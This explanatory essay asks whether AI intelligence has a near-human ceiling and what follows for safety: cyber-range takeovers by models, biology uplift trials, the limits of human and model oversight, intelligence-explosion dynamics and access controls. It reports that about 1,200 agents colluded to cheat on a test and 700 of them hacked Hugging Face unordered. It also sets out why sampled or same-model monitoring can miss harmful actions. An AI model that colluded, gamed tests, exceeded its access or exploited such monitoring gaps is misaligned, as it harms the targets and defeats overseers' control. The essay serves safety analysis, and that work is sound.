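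Compounding can make even a small forecasting error expensive. A forecaster who says 60 percent when the true chance is 70 percent expects a Brier score only 0.01 worse than perfect. Suppose, though, that she sells tickets for 60 cents that pay a dollar if the event happens. An opponent who knows the true chance could spend a quarter of his money on each of 100 such bets. If he won 70 of them, he would end up with nearly nine times what he started with. (Most people would raise the price or stop selling long before then.)

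Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game as an example of how a somewhat better player can defeat a far larger group. Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. But it was only one game, and Kasparov later admitted that he had read his opponents' discussions.

### Do abler people achieve much more?

Long-term studies can test Chollet's claim that people with very high IQs don't achieve correspondingly more. One is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971. It has followed thousands of Americans who did exceptionally well in a university entrance exam at about age 13.

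David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues studied children in the top 1 percent for mathematical ability and compared the top quarter of this group with the bottom quarter. As adults, those in the top quarter were several times as likely to have published scientific research or earned a patent. Even among people with the same level of degree, higher scores predicted more publications and patents. So greater ability seems to help in science even within the top 1 percent. Still, most people in the top quarter never earned a patent, and some of the difference may come from interest in science rather than ability.

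Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) found a different pattern in the earnings of about 59,000 Swedish men who had taken an ability test for military service. Men who earned more had generally scored higher, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about one man in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

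Extra ability may still raise earnings beyond this point. Suppose 1,000 men are very able and 9,000 are fairly able. Of the very able, 40 percent get a well-paid job and 2 percent make a fortune. Of the fairly able, 10 percent get a well-paid job and 1 percent make a fortune. The very able then make up 31 percent of the men in well-paid jobs (400 of 1,300) but only 18 percent of those with fortunes (20 of 110). The men with fortunes are less able on average than the men in well-paid jobs, even though being very able doubles a man's chance of making a fortune.

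The Swedish finding therefore shows that the highest incomes depend heavily on other things, such as luck or family background, but it doesn't show that ability stops helping. The army also graded its test on a nine-point scale whose top grade covers roughly the best 4 percent, so the scores can't separate the top quarter of the top 1 percent from the rest, which is where the American study found large differences.

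The two studies also measure different kinds of success. A discovery counts only if nobody has made it before, so a scientist who is slightly better than her rivals may get credit for work that they would soon have done. Salaries often depend on seniority and on which company happens to be doing well. We can't learn from either study how a machine outside the human range would do, but they suggest that the value of a small lead depends on how people give out rewards.

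Within a single project, a small lead can make a small difference to one result and a large difference to another. If one drug company works 2 percent faster than its rival on a drug that takes ten years to develop, patients get the drug about ten weeks sooner. But the faster company may win the patent and nearly all the profit, while its rival gets nothing.

Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for their telephone designs at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, which became one of the most valuable in history. Which of them won mattered little to the public but enormously to Gray. In the same way, a small lead for machines would matter much less to people who use their work than to people who compete with them.

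## How large could the gap be in the abilities that matter for safety?

Safety researchers worry that AI systems could break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, manipulate people, escape human supervision or speed up AI research until nobody can keep up. Even if Chollet is right that machines will never reason much better than the best people, a machine that only matches an expert can be dangerous if it works much faster or in thousands of places at once. For example, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, but its lead disappeared when researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did.

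### Breaking into computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten.

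By August, the two best models had succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. The Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded in one, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.)

Human experts can carry out these steps too, so the results don't show that machines reason better than experts. But machines can try again cheaply. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten and its attempts are independent, it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for two of Anthropic's earlier models. At that price, 22 attempts would cost less than $1,900.

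Repeated attempts are riskier against a real company because each failure may alert its defenders. The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way in.

Reports of real attacks also point to speed and scale. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to let hostile actors work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the attackers in several recent incidents used autonomous AI tools but exploited no new kinds of flaw. The tools can find simple weaknesses in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

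Most large organisations have such weaknesses. In the NCSC's annual report, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. An attacker who can try many organisations doesn't need to be good at breaking through strong defences.

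AISI spent five months preparing a harder simulation called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planned way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

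If Sol had almost no chance of success in any one attempt, running more copies of it would have helped very little. So speed and scale are enough only once a model can do the job at all. AISI also saw new behaviour in the two successful models, which formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that these models may be better than previous ones at solving problems on their own.

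That is evidence of a quality advantage over older models, but it doesn't show whether the new models reason better than the best human hackers. The conditions also favoured the new models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, no person or AI was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of only 15.4 hours and $168 per run, so an attacker could afford to use it against many targets.

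Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, but they may not have long. AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading private ones. Once a model is released for download, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use.

Scale can also be dangerous when nobody has ordered an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident from inside OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on a test and 700 of them joined the attack. A criminal who wanted 700 accomplices would have to find them, pay them and trust them all to keep quiet.

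### Can a chatbot teach laboratory skills?

In biology, the main worry about today's models is that they could give a beginner the abilities of a trained specialist. A model could do this without being better than specialists, so a limit on intelligence near the human level would offer no protection. The risk depends on how well a model can pass on skills that some people already have.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The main result was that 5.2 percent of the group with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

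Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times. The result therefore rules out an enormous benefit from those models, but the benefit could still be large enough to worry about.

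AI seems to help much more with written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models answered difficult biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. But laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowing what to do.

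No randomised trial appears to have tested models from 2026 in a laboratory. Newer models may give better advice, perhaps by looking at photographs of a failed experiment and explaining what went wrong. But cells won't grow faster, and a beginner will still need equipment, materials and practice.

### Can people check what machines do?

Human supervision may fail because there is too much to check or because people can't understand what they are checking. Machines can cause the first problem just by working faster or at a larger scale than people. In the Bun project, Sumner's copies of Claude wrote about 690 million tokens in 11 days. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 34,500 hours, or 19 years of full-time work, to read them all.

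A supervisor could skip the drafts and check only the finished program. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. If the translation is about as long and a careful reviewer checks 300 lines an hour, the review would take nearly 1,800 hours, or a full working year. A company would need about 30 reviewers to keep up with a project that one engineer was directing.

Supervisors can check a random sample instead. Suppose they examine 1 percent of an AI system's actions and recognise anything harmful they see. If the system does something harmful 300 times, they have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99^300). If it does only one harmful thing, they have a 1 percent chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover harmful behaviour that happens often, but it can't be relied on to prevent a disaster caused by a single action.

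They can also have other models check the work first and flag anything suspicious. This solves the volume problem if the checkers are reliable. But Sumner's project relied on copies of one model to review the work of others, and if every checker misses the same kind of mistake, adding more of them doesn't help.

A quality advantage would also make supervision harder, because extra time may not help people understand the work. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker language models supervise stronger ones in several games. They measured the gap in general ability in Elo points, which are also used to rate chess players. They estimated that, even with an efficient chain of intermediate supervisors, supervision of a system 400 points stronger would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate game and only about 10 percent of the time when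 the task was to spot hidden flaws in code.

A lead of 400 Elo points is large, giving an expected score of 91 percent in a direct contest, but it is far smaller than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. The games were between models, and people may do better or worse. Still, the results suggest that even a limited quality advantage could make supervision unreliable for some tasks. A ceiling on intelligence would help supervisors only if it were close enough to human ability to keep the gap small.

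### Ord's list of limits

The ability to do AI research could matter more than any of the others, because machines that were better at it could improve all the rest. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, which could do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that many recent models of intelligence explosions assume AI systems that do research as well as people and then use less and less computing power to do it. The same chips can therefore run more and more researchers, but no single researcher becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion, in which the researchers themselves would become more intelligent.

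Premise 2 would rule out an intelligence explosion that goes far beyond the human level, but not an efficiency explosion.

Ord also lists limits that could stop either kind of explosion, starting with the most fundamental:

1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose an unfair game and couldn't predict everything in a chaotic system.
2. **Resources.** A mind that used the energy of a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one limited to a single star, but it would take a very long time to build.
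3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
4. **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than another kind of program on the same hardware.
5. **Training data.** Some skills depend on information that nobody has written down.
6. **The starting system.** The first AI to improve itself may have flaws that stop the process early.

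Chollet's bound belongs at the top of this list, but any of the lower limits could take effect first. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Machines could therefore stay close to the human level for a while even if Chollet is wrong about how much room there is above it. But if a lower limit stopped them, progress could resume with a new kind of chip or algorithm.

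Progress would also depend on how long each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose each round makes AI systems 10 percent better. With one round a month, they become about three times as good in a year (1.1^12). With one round a week, they become about 140 times as good (1.1^52). Rewriting the software around a model can take an AI seconds, but training a better model takes months, and designing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord thinks progress would probably speed up as AI shortened these rounds, continue at a fast but steady rate once it couldn't shorten them further, and then level off.

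How big the gap looks also depends on how we measure it. Ord gives the example of a machine whose reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 to 99.99 percent. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. At perfect reliability that number becomes infinite, although the machine has gained only one percentage point. So a forecast that a measure will "go to infinity" can be true even if ability has a ceiling.

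### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Naam argues that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is now to become self-sustaining. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of research tasks it gave its own models. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete alone with 80 percent reliability would have taken a person about 15 minutes.

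Extrapolating from standard benchmark scores, Naam calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed tasks 16 times as long, about four hours, with the same reliability. He also notes Anthropic's report that AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of its research tasks but completed none entirely alone. Fully automated research would require a system to complete a long series of tasks over weeks or months.

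Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's research tasks differ from those in the tests, so the comparison is inexact. People may also step in to save time, even when the model would eventually have succeeded. And the figures stop in July, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They are good evidence that the loop couldn't run without people in the first half of 2026, but they don't show how long this will remain true.

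Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a less reassuring conclusion about whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, sustained acceleration requires AI both to take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough and to become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks it can already do.

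Neither efficiency nor breadth can make up for a lack of the other. If AI becomes very efficient but can't do certain essential tasks, the rest of the work has to wait for the people who do them. If it can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same computing power has to cover all of them.

For efficiency, the test is

returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort,

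and progress can sustain itself only if the answer is above 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems have been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the leading companies' research staff has been growing about 2.4-fold. In the logarithmic units that the formula uses, this is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Doubling the total research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than it needs to pay for the next doubling.

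The corresponding figure for taking over human tasks is 3.45, well above 1. But both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, progress sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Other published estimates of the efficiency figure include 0.83, from computer chess, and 1.89, from language models.

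Naam and Tadepalli differ partly because they use different evidence. Tadepalli's figures come from years in which companies were mostly adding human researchers, while Naam relies partly on experiments with teams of AI agents. Tadepalli's model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments and training, which could slow progress.

Tadepalli does agree with Naam that the number of researchers isn't all that matters. The usual economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This seems implausible to Tadepalli, whose model therefore includes tasks that an AI either can or can't do.

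But the AI in this model only has to take over the tasks people do now and do them ever more cheaply, without doing any task that is beyond people. Tadepalli counts higher-quality work on the same task as greater efficiency, so some of the efficiency gains could come from better reasoning. A ceiling on intelligence would end those gains, but gains from faster software and cheaper copies could continue.

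### What happens to forecasts if the gap has a cap?

Some forecasts assume a large gap between the best people and future machines. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, counts a system as superintelligent if, in virtually all mental work, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over a typical professional.

Chess shows that a lead of this size is possible in at least one field. A typical grandmaster has a rating of about 2500, and Carlsen's is about 300 points higher. By the AI Futures Project's definition, a superintelligent chess player would need a rating of about 3400, 600 points above Carlsen's. Stockfish's rating of 3627, taken at face value, is higher than that. But if premise 2 is true of general reasoning, no machine will ever have such a lead there through better thinking.

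The effect of a cap is easiest to see in the forecast that the group published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, which it has since replaced with a newer model. It estimated how much AI would speed up progress in AI software at each of four stages:

| Stage | Speed-up | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the best human programmers, but faster and with many copies | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Matches the best human AI researchers, but faster and with many copies | 25 | 2 weeks |
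| Is vastly better than the best human AI researchers | 250 | 1.5 days |
| Is vastly better than the best humans at virtually all mental work | 2,000 | 4 hours |

The first two stages don't require machines to reason better than the best people, so a cap just above the human level would rule out only the last two. A year's progress every two weeks would still be much too fast for most governments, which often take years to pass a law.

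The speed-up could also rise above 25 without any gain in intelligence. Even at the low end of Ord's estimates for teams of AI agents, a team with 100 times as many copies would work ten times as fast. This would raise the speed-up from 25 to 250, unless the copies had to wait for experiments to finish. A cap on intelligence would make such forecasts less extreme, but people could still lose control of AI because of its speed.

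### What should safety planners prepare for?

If all three of Chollet's premises are true, people with good tools can keep up with machines, and safety work can build on ordinary security. Companies should then fix old weaknesses, give defenders the same tools as attackers and train enough people to use them. This plan would fail if premise 3 were false, because an organisation that expects its staff to keep up may have no other safeguards when they can't.

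If intelligence has a nearby limit but people can't match machines' speed and scale, planners should worry most about the volume of work machines do. They could limit how many copies an organisation runs without supervision, require approval for important actions and use automated checks to choose what people review.

If there is no nearby limit, human approval may become a formality, since people would be signing off on plans they can't evaluate. Planners would then have to act before systems reach that point. The options Ord mentions include a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a month and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. He also suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, because a rapid fall in those times would be an early sign of an intelligence explosion.

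Luuk thinks planners should pay less attention to intelligence. He argues that an AI system can do harm by discovering something new, by following known instructions, or by using powers somebody has given it. Only the first depends on great intelligence, and in the physical world it also requires slow experiments. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

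In one of Luuk's simulations, each physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones. He therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can do and know. An AI should have only the access its job requires, and critical actions should require a physical key or approval from more than one person.

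He replies to those who would rather limit intelligence that if machines improve themselves very quickly, nobody will have time to hold them back, so the restrictions have to be in place beforehand. If machines improve slowly enough for people to intervene, he argues, restrictions on access will have time to work too. Even a less intelligent system can follow a dangerous recipe or misuse a password.

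One objection is that purely digital work escapes most of these limits. A program can test thousands of ideas in the time it takes to set up one laboratory experiment, and both hacking and much of AI research are digital. Luuk accepts this exception and concludes that control over access matters even more for digital work. He wants designers to put "physics in the loop" by adding steps that software can't complete alone.

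This advice depends on restrictions that a capable system can't get around. Luuk considers the objection that every complex system has a flaw and that a superintelligent machine would find it. He admits that if this is true, controlling access is ultimately futile, and we would have to rely on machines that don't want to do harm. But he replies that whether such a flaw exists, and whether an attacker can use it before anyone responds, depends on the particular system.

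The Zero Energy results make that reply less comforting, because two models repeatedly found ways into a network even though its designers had not planned any. But nobody was there to stop them, and the median run took 15 hours or more, which might have given an alert security team time to respond. Luuk expects companies to resist such controls, since customers want AI agents that can do a lot without waiting for permission.

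The protection a delay offers also depends on what the attacker wants. A bank that holds every large transfer for a day gives its staff time to notice a theft, however intelligent the thief. The same delay doesn't help a hospital after an intruder has copied its patient records.
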